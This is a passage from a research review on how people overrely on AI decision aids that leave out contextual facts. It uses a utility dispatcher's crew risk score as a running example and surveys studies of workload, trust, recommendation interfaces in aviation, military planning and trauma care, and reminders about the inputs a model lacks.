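| Ingredient to remove, suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Ingredient to remove, forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| Both choices, suggestion shown immediately | 3% | 30% | 68% |
| Both choices, forcing designs | 9% | 26% | 65% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI from 64% to 48% when participants chose which ingredient to remove. The drop from 30% to 26% for the whole decision could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more also followed its wrong suggestions more often when choosing what to remove, but the researchers found no such relationship for the whole decision.

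One likely reason is how the whole decision was scored. A participant who removed the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice, but picked a different replacement from the one it suggested, counted as making her own mistake even though the AI had misled her. If a dispatcher uses the score to judge the risk but chooses the crew herself, a measure of the whole decision could likewise understate the score's influence.

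The benefit of the forcing designs was barely visible in trust ratings, which averaged 3.91 when the suggestion appeared immediately and 3.72 with the forcing designs, a difference that could be due to chance. Much overreliance also remained. In cases the AI got wrong, participants using the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for participants without any AI. The improvement in the whole decision came mostly from people who enjoy demanding mental work.

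Later results conflict. In the student task, people who gave their own answer first followed the AI's wrong predictions more often than people who saw its prediction immediately. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the people who answered first were more open to the AI's view because they had already spent time on the case. The researchers also cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

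The two tasks offered different opportunities to catch a mistake. A participant who looked carefully at the plate could see what the AI had missed, whereas the table of student data gave no clear sign that a prediction was wrong. If that explains the conflict, answering first should help a dispatcher most when she has already spoken to the foreman. This is a guess, though, and the increase in overreliance in the student task rests on only four wrong predictions. (The next section compares ways of presenting advice in more detail.)

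### The NASA-TLX scales

The NASA-TLX (short for Task Load Index) asks people to rate a task they have just finished on six scales, usually from 0 to 100:

- Mental demand is how much thinking, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand is how much bodily work it required.
- Temporal demand is how rushed the person felt.
- Performance is how well she thinks she did, with 0 for perfect and 100 for failure.
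- Effort is how hard she had to work to perform as she did.
- Frustration is how irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt.

In the original version, she also compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. There are 15 pairs. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, and the overall score is:

Workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings.

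Omitting a factor can reduce workload, because the operator has less to read and compare. It can also increase it, because she has to find the missing fact and decide how much it matters. The ratings below, which are invented, show how a dispatcher's workload might change:

| Scale | No score | Score, doesn't ring the foreman | Score, rings and weighs his condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 30 | 70 |
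| Physical demand | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| Performance | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Effort | 60 | 30 | 65 |
| Frustration | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 25 | 45 |

A manager who looked only at the averages might decide that the dispatcher in the middle column was using the software best. Her performance rating adds to the problem because she estimates it herself, and if she never learned that the crew was exhausted, she has no reason to think she did badly.

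### Evidence for less work and more

The evidence that a shorter display reduces workload is indirect. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 Army aviators on a set of simultaneous tasks, some of which automation could take over. In sessions where the display showed what the automation was doing and why, workload was higher and the aviators handled the tasks less efficiently, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The extra information concerned the automation itself, not a fact missing from its advice, so the study shows only that additional information can increase workload and reduce efficiency.

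Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants rated the meal task as less difficult with the AI (about 2.9 out of 5) than without it (3.7). This difference reflects the benefit of having any aid at all, so it can't show whether a more complete aid would have made the task easier or harder.

Evidence that AI decision aids add to operators' workload comes mainly from interviews and theory. Professional pilots interviewed for *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) said they would not trust AI blindly but also objected to reviewing every recommendation. They worried that AI that couldn't cope with a complex situation would become a burden when they were busiest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that for people who consider themselves experts, part of the burden is repeatedly judging whether to trust the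 AI. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment worked slightly slower with the AI, but they could have spent the extra time reading its predictions as well as weighing them.

None of these studies compared people's workload when the same aid included a fact and when it omitted that fact. According to Cau (2025), studies of AI-assisted decisions rarely measure mental load during the task.

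### Why an easy task can be a warning

Operators can reduce their workload by not checking an aid's advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) note that contextual factors can make the advice wrong, but that limiting how often operators verify it can still be a sensible strategy. For example, a dispatcher with 40 jobs and one telephone can't call every foreman to check the advice.

Participants who found the meal task more difficult were more likely to pick the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but less likely to when it was right. The extra difficulty may reflect the effort of checking the plate against the AI's list, or people may have found the task hard because they noticed that the two didn't match. The single difficulty rating covers much less than the NASA-TLX.

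Researchers need to compare workload ratings with records of what people did. If a new aid halves a dispatcher's workload rating and she still calls as many foremen as before, the reduction is probably real. If her calls have also halved, the rating may have fallen because she is doing less of the job. Comparing her ratings and calls in critical cases would show whether the calls she stopped making mattered.

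### Measuring workload from brain activity

A questionnaire at the end of a session can't show which decisions were hard. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, used EEG to measure workload separately for each decision. Participants identified objects in 240 blurred or distorted images, choosing from four options within six seconds. They then saw the answer of an AI that was right 80% of the time, and chose again. For half of the images, a heatmap showed which parts had most influenced the AI.

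The workload measure was the ratio of two kinds of brain activity:

Workload index = theta power at the front of the head / alpha power towards the back

Theta and alpha are rhythms in the EEG signal, and theta is the slower of the two. Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall as a task becomes more demanding, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio indicates more workload. A clustering program used this ratio to sort each person's decisions into high and low workload. Its grouping matched the researchers' classification of easy and hard images 79% of the time.

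The researchers recruited 45 people and analyzed data from 34, excluding those with more than ten incomplete responses. Participants' odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload. They were no better at accepting correct advice under high workload, so they weren't just following the AI more often. The heatmaps had no significant effect on resisting wrong advice or accepting correct advice. When workload was low, people using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but when it was high, they did worse than the AI alone.

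Some of the increase in overreliance may come from how it was measured. Zhang and colleagues counted a case as overreliance if a person's first answer was wrong and she switched to a different wrong answer from the AI. They left the case out if she kept her own wrong answer. People give more wrong first answers on hard images, so this rule adds cases of overreliance there without adding any cases of resisting bad advice.

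Zhang and colleagues took their EEG measure of workload from the first decision, before the AI's answer appeared, so it reflects how hard the image was to recognise rather than how hard the person worked to check the AI. Someone who can't make out the image has little to compare with the AI's answer. The EEG finding therefore doesn't contradict the meal task, in which people who reported more difficulty caught more of the AI's mistakes. The dispatcher's workload can likewise be high because the case is baffling or because she is checking it carefully, and overreliance is more likely when the case is baffling.

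Hard cases don't always lead people to follow an aid. In the USAARL study, aviators complied more when their workload was higher, but in the second experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants complied less on harder collision problems. The aid was less reliable on those problems, and participants trusted it less. In the EEG study, the AI was about equally accurate on easy and hard images, so participants had less reason to distrust it on hard ones.

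### Trust after a discovered omission

Suppose the dispatcher learns, after a near-accident, that the score has never included fatigue. In the earlier example, a 10% score was far too low for exhausted crews but nearly right for rested ones. She should stop taking the score at face value for exhausted crews but has little reason to change how she uses it for rested ones.

If the designers left fatigue out of the score, they may have left out other things, such as the crew's experience. An operator who discovers the omission would be reasonable to doubt the score somewhat more until she has a list of what it includes, but not to stop using it altogether.

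There is little direct evidence on what operators do when an AI decision aid omits contextual information. The closest experiments exposed people to other kinds of fault, and their results were mixed.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a general and lasting loss of trust after an AI gave confident wrong answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with the AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and the researchers used the bet as a measure of trust. For one group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers after the tenth question and then returned to normal.

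People who had seen the five mistakes went on to bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents for people who had not. Their bets were still lower over the last 20 questions. They also became worse at judging when the AI was right, and won about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. After a single confident mistake, bets fell by so little that the drop could have been due to chance.

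The questions had fictional premises so that participants couldn't look up the answers. This also meant that participants had no knowledge that could explain why the AI had failed on those five questions, so it made some sense for them to be cautious about all the later ones. The dispatcher does have an explanation, and she can use it to work out which jobs to worry about. The experiment can't show whether operators in her position limit their distrust to those jobs.

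Distrust can also spread from one feature of an aid to others. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), some participants worked with an AI whose stated confidence was too low, and some of these had help judging whether that confidence was accurate. Those with help appropriately trusted the AI's confidence less than those without it, but they also trusted its predictions less (4.4 compared with 5.0) and its overall capability less (4.3 compared with 4.9), although an underconfident AI is right more often than its confidence suggests.

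*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students decided task by task how much to trust a general-purpose AI agent, and trusted it least with a task that was irreversible and visible to outsiders. So people can trust the same system for one purpose and not for another. The dispatcher has a harder distinction to make, because releasing a rested crew and releasing an exhausted one are the same task on the same screen.

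Trust may also recover too soon, as it did with the bathing robot. Fike and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may blame a failure on a temporary outside cause instead of a lasting weakness in the system. If the dispatcher decides that the near-accident happened because one foreman had a bad night, she may soon trust the score as much as before, even though it still omits fatigue.

A direct test would need trust ratings and decisions for both kinds of job, before and after dispatchers learn of the omission. Suppose dispatchers rated their trust at 4 for every job beforehand, and one job in five involves a crew too exhausted to send. If trust falls to 2 for those jobs and stays at 4 for the rest, the average is 3.6. If it falls to 3 for every job, the average is 3. The bigger drop wouldn't necessarily mean that dispatchers had learned more, because they would also distrust the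 score on many jobs where it was right. The researchers should also repeat the ratings some weeks later, with a comparison group that never learned of the omission, to see whether the distinction lasts.

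## Comparing interfaces that present the advice differently

The electricity company could change how dispatchers use its risk score without changing the score itself. The software could show the score as soon as a job opens, show it only when the dispatcher asks, or show the weather and equipment details without a score. None of these changes would give the software any information about the foreman's fatigue, but one of them might make the dispatcher more likely to act on what she knows about it.

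Researchers have compared these interfaces mainly in aviation, military planning and medicine. Most participants were professionals, so the results are more relevant to a dispatcher's work than those from a film quiz. But professionals are hard to recruit, and the groups are small.

### Three ways to plan a route around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 airline pilots on a tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. The researchers assigned ten at random to each of three versions:

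- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking on points, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case opened, chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

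All three versions gave access to the same weather displays, and every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain when it searched for a route, so it left out the chance that the forecast was wrong, a factor that any experienced pilot knows about.

In the third case, the omitted information changed which route was best. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast showed the gap between them staying open, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two could have merged. Layton and colleagues considered the eastern route very poor and a western one clearly more reasonable.

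The figures below are the number of pilots, out of ten, who made each choice:

| Case and choice | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the computer's exact route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: the more efficient direction, which the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: the computer's northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the second case, the suggestions helped. Four of the sketching pilots went south around a storm, into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display. There were many possible routes, and pilots drawing their own had trouble finding the best one.

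Only the third case matters for safety, and its result is the least certain. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the poor route, compared with four of the ten who saw it automatically. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30. If the interface made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 30% of experiments. The result remains inconclusive when the two groups that could get routes from the computer are combined (7 of 20 against 1 of 10, p ≈ 0.21).

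The clearest evidence that the interface changed decisions comes from the first case, where the difference was far too large to be due to chance. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took its exact route, while six of the ten sketching pilots stayed further from the storm. None of these routes was unsafe. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that a computer's suggestion can make pilots more likely to choose it, but only tentative evidence that it leads them into danger.

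The design has two other limits. The sketching group still had help from the computer, which calculated fuel and altitude for every route they drew. Pilots in the automatic group had seen two good suggestions before the third case, which may have made them more willing to accept a bad one. This sequence is realistic, since an aid that omits a factor usually gives good advice, but part of the effect could come from the earlier good suggestions rather than from the way the aid presented the route.

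### Looking at alternatives and still choosing badly

Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that the four pilots in the automatic group accepted the eastern route without thinking. In the third case, all 30 pilots looked at the weather radar. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Yet the automatic group also chose the poor route most often.

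The pilots thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow how this happened. Several pilots in the automatic group began with the computer's eastern route, then drew or requested a western one and checked it for turbulence. They rejected it because the display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. Seeing no other option, they went back to the eastern route. They had ruled out the alternative on a single criterion, a shortcut psychologists call elimination by aspects, and had never considered how the eastern route would turn out if the forecast was wrong.

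One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had picked. The sketching pilot who had drawn the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer said the same. He had chosen one point at a time, always moving away from the nearest storm, and ended up committed to the east without ever comparing the two directions. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed, so having pilots plan the route themselves did not guarantee a good plan.

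These pilots still relied too much on the computer, but the remedy depends on why. Telling them to consider alternatives before accepting its route would have achieved very little, because nearly all of them were already doing so.

The first case suggests that sketching protected pilots because it showed them the relevant facts as they chose a route, not because it made them more suspicious of the computer than the others. To draw a route north of the storm, a pilot had to zoom in and choose between two next points on the map, and at that scale he could see that one of them would take the plane close to the forecast storm. Several pilots then said aloud that the storm might move further than predicted. Pilots who received a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

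A dispatcher whose software presents a finished plan, with a crew already assigned, may approve it after checking only the weather and the score. If she has to pick the crew herself, she will see how long each one has been on shift. Effects like these are hard to predict from the design alone. Layton and colleagues expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee that this would happen in their first case.

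Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, extended the work to 27 airline dispatchers. They report that a recommendation shown early in a person's evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how the person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The paper also covers 30 pilots who used the same three designs, but these are apparently the pilots from the 1994 experiment, so only the dispatcher data are new. Those data are still useful because planning routes from the ground is a large part of a dispatcher's job.

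### An aid that left out a whole class of plans

*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, looked for the same effect in military planning. Weasel is a program that lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given what intelligence analysts believe about the terrain and the enemy's resources. It is more systematic than even expert analysts, who sometimes overlook a possibility. Analysts can switch some of its assumptions about the enemy on and off.

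Eighteen members of the US armed forces each worked through three scenarios and produced a set of possible enemy plans for each one. Five were experts, with at least six years of experience, and 13 were intermediates. In the third scenario, Weasel's list left out every plan in which the enemy guarded all the possible approaches. Two evaluators with Army experience scored each set from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

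Over all three scenarios, Weasel improved the quality of the plans. The intermediates' scores rose close to the experts' level, while the experts' scores did not change significantly. In the third scenario, Weasel's own list scored very badly, but participants who had its help scored about as well as those working by hand, and slightly better on average. In the flight-planning study, by contrast, the aid's bad suggestion seemed to make decisions worse.

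However, the average doesn't show some individual failures. Only one participant left out the guarded approaches when working by hand, but more did so after using Weasel. Hayes and colleagues first say that three of the 18 repeated the program's mistake, but then say that three of "the five" who made the omission were experts, and later discuss five users again. Five is probably correct, because two separate breakdowns depend on it. Even five against one is too small a difference to rule out chance.

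If the figure is five, three of the study's five experts repeated the omission, compared with two of the 13 intermediates. These numbers are tiny, but they don't support the idea that experience protects people from an aid's omissions.

The study also tested whether making a plan first helps. Participants used three methods, one per scenario. In two, they made plans by hand before seeing Weasel's, and in the third they saw Weasel's list first. Four of the five participants who repeated the omission had made their own plans first. Hayes and colleagues conclude that presentation order did not have the protective effect reported for the flight planner.

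The data don't support that conclusion. Two of the three methods started with the participant's own plans, so three or four of the five would be expected to come from those methods even if order made no difference. If the researchers spread the methods evenly over the scenarios, the rates were 4 in 12 for people who planned first and 1 in 6 for people who saw the list first. These numbers are too small to show whether planning first helps, harms or does nothing.

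Hayes and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the difference between the two aids. The flight planner recommended one risky route, and a pilot who accepted it flew into danger. Weasel produced an incomplete list, which a human planner could keep and add to. The dispatcher's software might fail in either way. A low score for a job with an exhausted crew is like the risky route, because acting on it sends the crew out. A hazard list that omits fatigue is more like Weasel's, because the dispatcher can add fatigue without contradicting anything on it.

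### Recommendations and hints in the cockpit

Thirty years after the first flight-planning study, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots a more modern aid for a similar problem. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. The aid, which ran on a tablet beside a flight simulator, showed the surrounding airports on a map and in a table, with their weather, runways and distance. The researchers compared four versions, with eight pilots using each:

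- The baseline version showed the map and table with no AI.
- The recommendation version appeared only when something went wrong. It ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- The hint version ran throughout the flight and coloured possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations once something went wrong.

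In the critical case, the pilots were about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The aid's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground transport to Hamburg. But the closure affected every other flight heading for Hamburg too, and many of them would divert to Hanover. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover filled up.

The aid did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots beforehand that the AI considered only what was in its table, and had encouraged them to think about whatever they would consider on a real flight. In a discussion before the experiment, four other pilots had brought up the traffic in Hanover unprompted, so the pilots in the experiment could be expected to think of it too.

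Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as overreliant if he or she chose Hanover without considering traffic. If a pilot did raise the subject, the researchers replied, as air traffic control would, that Hanover was running out of room. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals (calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small groups):

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 95% interval | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
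|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 (13%) | 2–47% | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 (75%) | 41–93% | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 (50%) | 22–78% | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 (38%) | 14–69% | 5 of 8 |

Overreliance was six times as common with recommendations as with the baseline. The difference was statistically significant by a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase (p = 0.02), and a two-sided test gives about 0.04. But the researchers compared three AI versions with the baseline, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise even the one-sided p-value slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The interval around the sixfold increase runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing.

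The differences between the three AI versions are less certain still. Three of the eight pilots using the combined version chose Hanover, compared with six of the eight using recommendations alone. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time. The study therefore gives some reason to think that recommendations make pilots overlook what the aid omits, but very little evidence that adding hints during the flight prevents it.

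The last column of the table also weakens the case for the baseline somewhat. Seven baseline pilots avoided Hanover, but only five gave traffic as a reason. The other two picked Berlin because it was closer and never discussed Hanover in depth, so they made the right decision without thinking of traffic, the omitted factor. Measured by how many pilots thought of traffic, the combined version did as well as the baseline. Both pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

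Even hints can steer people. The hint version of the aid never told pilots to fly to Hanover, but it made the alternatives look worse by marking slightly wet runways in red at Berlin and several other airports. Pilots using the baseline version read the same information and either dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw it in red found it hard to ignore, although they judged the runways safe. One said that red "doesn't look so good" and that this had made him look at Hanover.

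In one of the two other scenarios, which the researchers had planned as contrasts, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea and the aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected participants to resist the recommendation, because pilots in the earlier discussion had said they would rather fly to Faro or turn back to Tenerife. Instead, 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight baseline pilots also chose it, because it was about ten minutes closer. Without this baseline, the result would have looked like strong evidence of the AI's influence.

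There was mixed evidence that showing a recommendation at once speeds up decisions, which is the usual argument for doing it. In the first scenario, an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster than those with the baseline, although the smallest gain, with recommendations alone, could be due to chance. Recommendations alone were no faster than hints alone in any scenario. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca as a precaution during normal flight, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan.

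Each pilot flew alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots who check each other's thinking. A second pilot might well have mentioned the traffic.

### Showing several options at once

Layton and colleagues suggested that an aid could show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose. They did not test this, and they warned that people might fixate on the options shown and miss a better one. The two later studies partly support this warning, although neither compared one option with several. The diversion aid could recommend up to three airports, and most of the pilots who saw only its recommendations still chose the first. Weasel showed four enemy plans in its flawed scenario, and all four had the same gap.

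Options from one model will usually share its omissions. If the dispatcher's software doesn't account for fatigue, all three crews it proposes for a job may be exhausted. Choosing between them might make her think harder about distance and equipment, which the software already handles well. The flight-planning proposal is more likely to work because its options would differ on what the computer leaves out. A northern and a southern route are exposed to different forecast errors, so a pilot who compares them may start to wonder which is safer if the storm moves.

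### Information with and without a recommendation

If recommendations can mislead, one alternative is to give operators well-organised information instead. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in the treatment of injured children in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American hospital systems watched 12 short simulated cases based on real patients. They decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

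Each participant saw three cases with no AI, three with a display that summarised the findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones, and six with that display plus a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They told participants that it could make mistakes but not how often. They analysed 816 decisions by 34 people, after excluding another participant who had technical problems.

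The results are easy to misread. An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct decision under two conditions, and a ratio of 1 means no difference:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 | 0.15 |

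Participants did clearly better with information and a recommendation than with no AI, but not with information alone. Whether the recommendation itself helped depends on the direct comparison between the two displays, and the difference there could be due to chance. The experiment also collected twice as many decisions with recommendations as with information alone, which made it easier to detect a benefit for the full display.

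The timing of participants' answers is another reason for caution. The recommendation appeared only after all the other information, and in 134 of the 408 decisions that were meant to include one, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation did appear, participants changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times, and another 29 times they first answered after seeing it and were correct. In most of the other cases that ended with a correct answer, they had already answered correctly before the recommendation appeared.

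Wrong recommendations seem to have done little damage. Participants saw 71 of them and ended with the wrong answer in 34 cases, but in 26 of those they had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. In two others they switched to the wrong answer after seeing the recommendation, and in six they gave their first answer only after seeing it. The wrong recommendations therefore introduced at most eight of the errors, though they may also have discouraged some participants from correcting a mistake they had already made.

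These figures are much more reassuring than those for the Hanover diversion, perhaps partly because the doctors had usually formed a view before the recommendation arrived. Several said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and reconsider, while 12 ignored the recommendations altogether. The two studies also differ in what was wrong with the advice. The diversion aid failed because it left out traffic, whereas the trauma researchers planted errors in borderline cases without tying them to any fact that the doctor had and the AI lacked. The trauma study therefore shows how doctors handle fallible advice, but not how they would handle an aid that never took account of, say, what a parent had told them.

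Participants worried much more about bias from recommendations than about bias from the summary, which one of them called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues think this confidence could be misplaced, because a summary can emphasise the wrong finding or leave one out. The red runways in the diversion study show how this might happen. A dispatcher who distrusts a risk score might accept a neat list of weather and equipment facts as complete, and nothing on the list would remind her that information about the crew is missing.

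### Dashboards and chatbots

A conversational assistant changes the form of the advice more, because the user has to ask for it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compared an assistant of this kind with a dashboard of charts and tables. In the study, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries each used one of the two interfaces to complete three tasks with the same simulated factory data. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could look up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records.

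Compared with the dashboard, the chatbot reduced the managers' perceived workload and made the easier tasks quicker, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Presumably this is because a manager comparing several machines can see them side by side on a dashboard, but has to remember a chatbot's answers or scroll back through them. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, from simple to complex, so growing familiarity with the interfaces could also account for some of the change. Neither interface was consistently more accurate.

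The study provides less evidence about reliance. A dashboard makes no recommendation that a manager could accept or reject, so the researchers measured only intended reliance. The managers did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions, but that doesn't show whether they would have followed a wrong answer. Both interfaces also drew on the same data, so neither lacked a fact that the other had.

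The comparison doesn't cover a risk specific to conversation, which is that users may not tell the chatbot everything it needs to know. The factory chatbot fetched its own data, so a manager couldn't forget to mention a machine alarm. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public often gave a chatbot an incomplete account of a medical scenario. That trial didn't include a form or dashboard for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have provided more of the facts through a different interface.

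With a chatbot, the dispatcher could type that the foreman is exhausted, which a fixed risk score does not let her do. But if she asks only whether tonight's job is safe, the chatbot may answer from the weather and the inspection record, and she may not notice that she never mentioned the foreman.

### Which differences recur

The best-supported effect is that people are more likely to follow an aid that omits important information when it gives them a ready-made recommendation. This effect appears in both aviation experiments that included such an omission. In the storm case, 1 pilot in 10 followed the aid without a recommendation and 4 in 10 did with one. In the airport closure case, the figures were 1 in 8 and 6 in 8. Neither result is strong alone, but an exact test combining them gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.01. Of the groups that could get the computer's suggestions or hints,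 this test includes only the most affected one in each experiment, but including all of them weakens the result only slightly.

A larger problem is that the combined result rests on only two situations, a storm and a closed airport. Both aids presented a single best answer that looked reasonable at first. In the Weasel study, where the flawed advice was a list that people could add to, average quality did not drop, and only the count of repeated omissions is consistent with the combined result.

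Evidence on whether people should commit to their own answer before seeing the advice is contradictory. The pilots who sketched their own routes did better in the critical case, the Weasel study had too few participants to settle the question, and the meal-planning and student-support experiments had opposite results. Sketching may have helped the pilots less because it came first than because drawing a route required a close-up view of the storm. If so, asking the dispatcher to type "go" or "wait" before she sees the score would achieve less than asking her to choose the crew.

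Several other findings each come from one study. The diversion experiment suggests that hints during normal work protect people from later recommendations, but with eight pilots in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. In the same experiment, coloured warnings led people towards a worse option, and the pilots' own explanations make this finding fairly believable. The advantage of adding recommendations to information in trauma care is uncertain, and the finding of lower workload with the chatbot comes from a larger study that did not test omitted factors.

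An electricity company choosing a screen for its dispatchers has some reason to avoid one that opens each job with the AI's recommendation, but much less reason to pick any particular alternative. It could learn more by testing two screens with its own dispatchers, using enough jobs with exhausted crews to show a difference.

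## Telling the operator what is missing, or adding it to the aid

Whichever screen the company chooses, the dispatcher still has to realise that the score doesn't account for the crew. The company could tell her so, show her the facts that go into the score, show how uncertain the score is, or let her enter the foreman's condition herself. Researchers have tried versions of all four, mostly with members of the public recruited online.

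### Reminding the operator what the model lacks

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence beside the score, such as "This score does not include the crew's condition". This stops the dispatcher from assuming that a low score accounts for what she heard in the foreman's voice. It also points her to the specific factor to consider, unlike designs that make people answer before they see the advice.

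Holstein and colleagues tested reminders of this kind in their house-price experiment. For each house, participants saw eight facts and a model's predicted price. The researchers had built the model without three of those facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Including them would have raised the model's accuracy from 69.8% to 80.6%. Participants priced 12 houses and learned the true price after each one, then priced 12 more with no feedback. The missing facts pointed to a higher price for half of the houses and a lower price for the other half, so participants could not do well by always pricing above the model's prediction.

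One group was not told that any information was missing. Before training, a second group got a single message listing the three facts. The third group got the same message and also saw the three facts highlighted in yellow beside every house, with a note suggesting that participants consider them.

The repeated reminders changed how people combined the information. The researchers tried to reconstruct each person's prices from the model's price and the three missing facts alone, and the average squared error of the reconstruction fell by almost half in the third group. The drop came entirely from people with a lot of experience browsing homes. Without the repeated reminders, many of them seem to have ignored the model's price and judged each house from scratch, and one said this was because the model lacked information. With the repeated reminders, more people started from the model's price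 and adjusted it for what the model lacked, as Bayes' rule requires. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials, the most informative of the three facts.

Prompting did not clearly improve accuracy. On average, participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by $17,466 with no prompt, $15,560 with the single message and $20,226 with repeated reminders, and neither prompted group differed significantly from the unprompted one. The unprompted group may not have needed much help, because with only eight facts to read and feedback on every practice house, they could learn that bathrooms and finish mattered. Reminders might help child-abuse call screeners more, since they have hundreds of facts on the screen and don't find out right away how a case turned out.

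The single message seems to have made less experienced participants' predictions slightly worse. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to use it, and that naming the missing facts each time limited their doubts. The evidence that the single message did harm is weak. The estimated effect is only about twice its standard error, and the published regression accounts for differences between houses but not between participants, who each made 12 of the predictions. Ignoring differences between participants usually makes a result look more certain than it is.

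In Zhang, Feger and colleagues' airport-closure experiment, telling pilots once beforehand what the AI considered was also not enough. Most of those who saw only its recommendations still overlooked traffic. A note about traffic beside the recommendation might have helped, but the researchers didn't test one.

Reminders can also encourage double counting. The type of heating predicts a house's price well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, because the model already captured most of that information through related facts. Participants did not double count the heating when it was highlighted in yellow, perhaps because ten of the 12 practice houses had the same heating and they learned from the feedback to ignore it.

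With a soft factor, the designers usually can't check for this overlap, because they have no data on it. The electricity company doesn't know how much of the fatigue risk its score already covers by counting night work. A more careful reminder would be "This score does not include the crew's condition, but it is already higher for night jobs."

### Showing the operator the inputs

The company could list the model's features instead of naming what is missing. The dispatcher could then see that the score includes the weather and the inspection record but nothing about the crew. Showing each feature's value as well would let her notice an out-of-date forecast.

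The best evidence for a plain list comes from *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, where a feature list cut error by 25% even though the algorithm remained a black box. The list counters people's habit of giving the algorithm a constant weight, because it shows them where they have something to add and where they don't. But the participants were predicting product demand online, and a fact about a product is probably easier to recognise as private information than a flat tone of voice.

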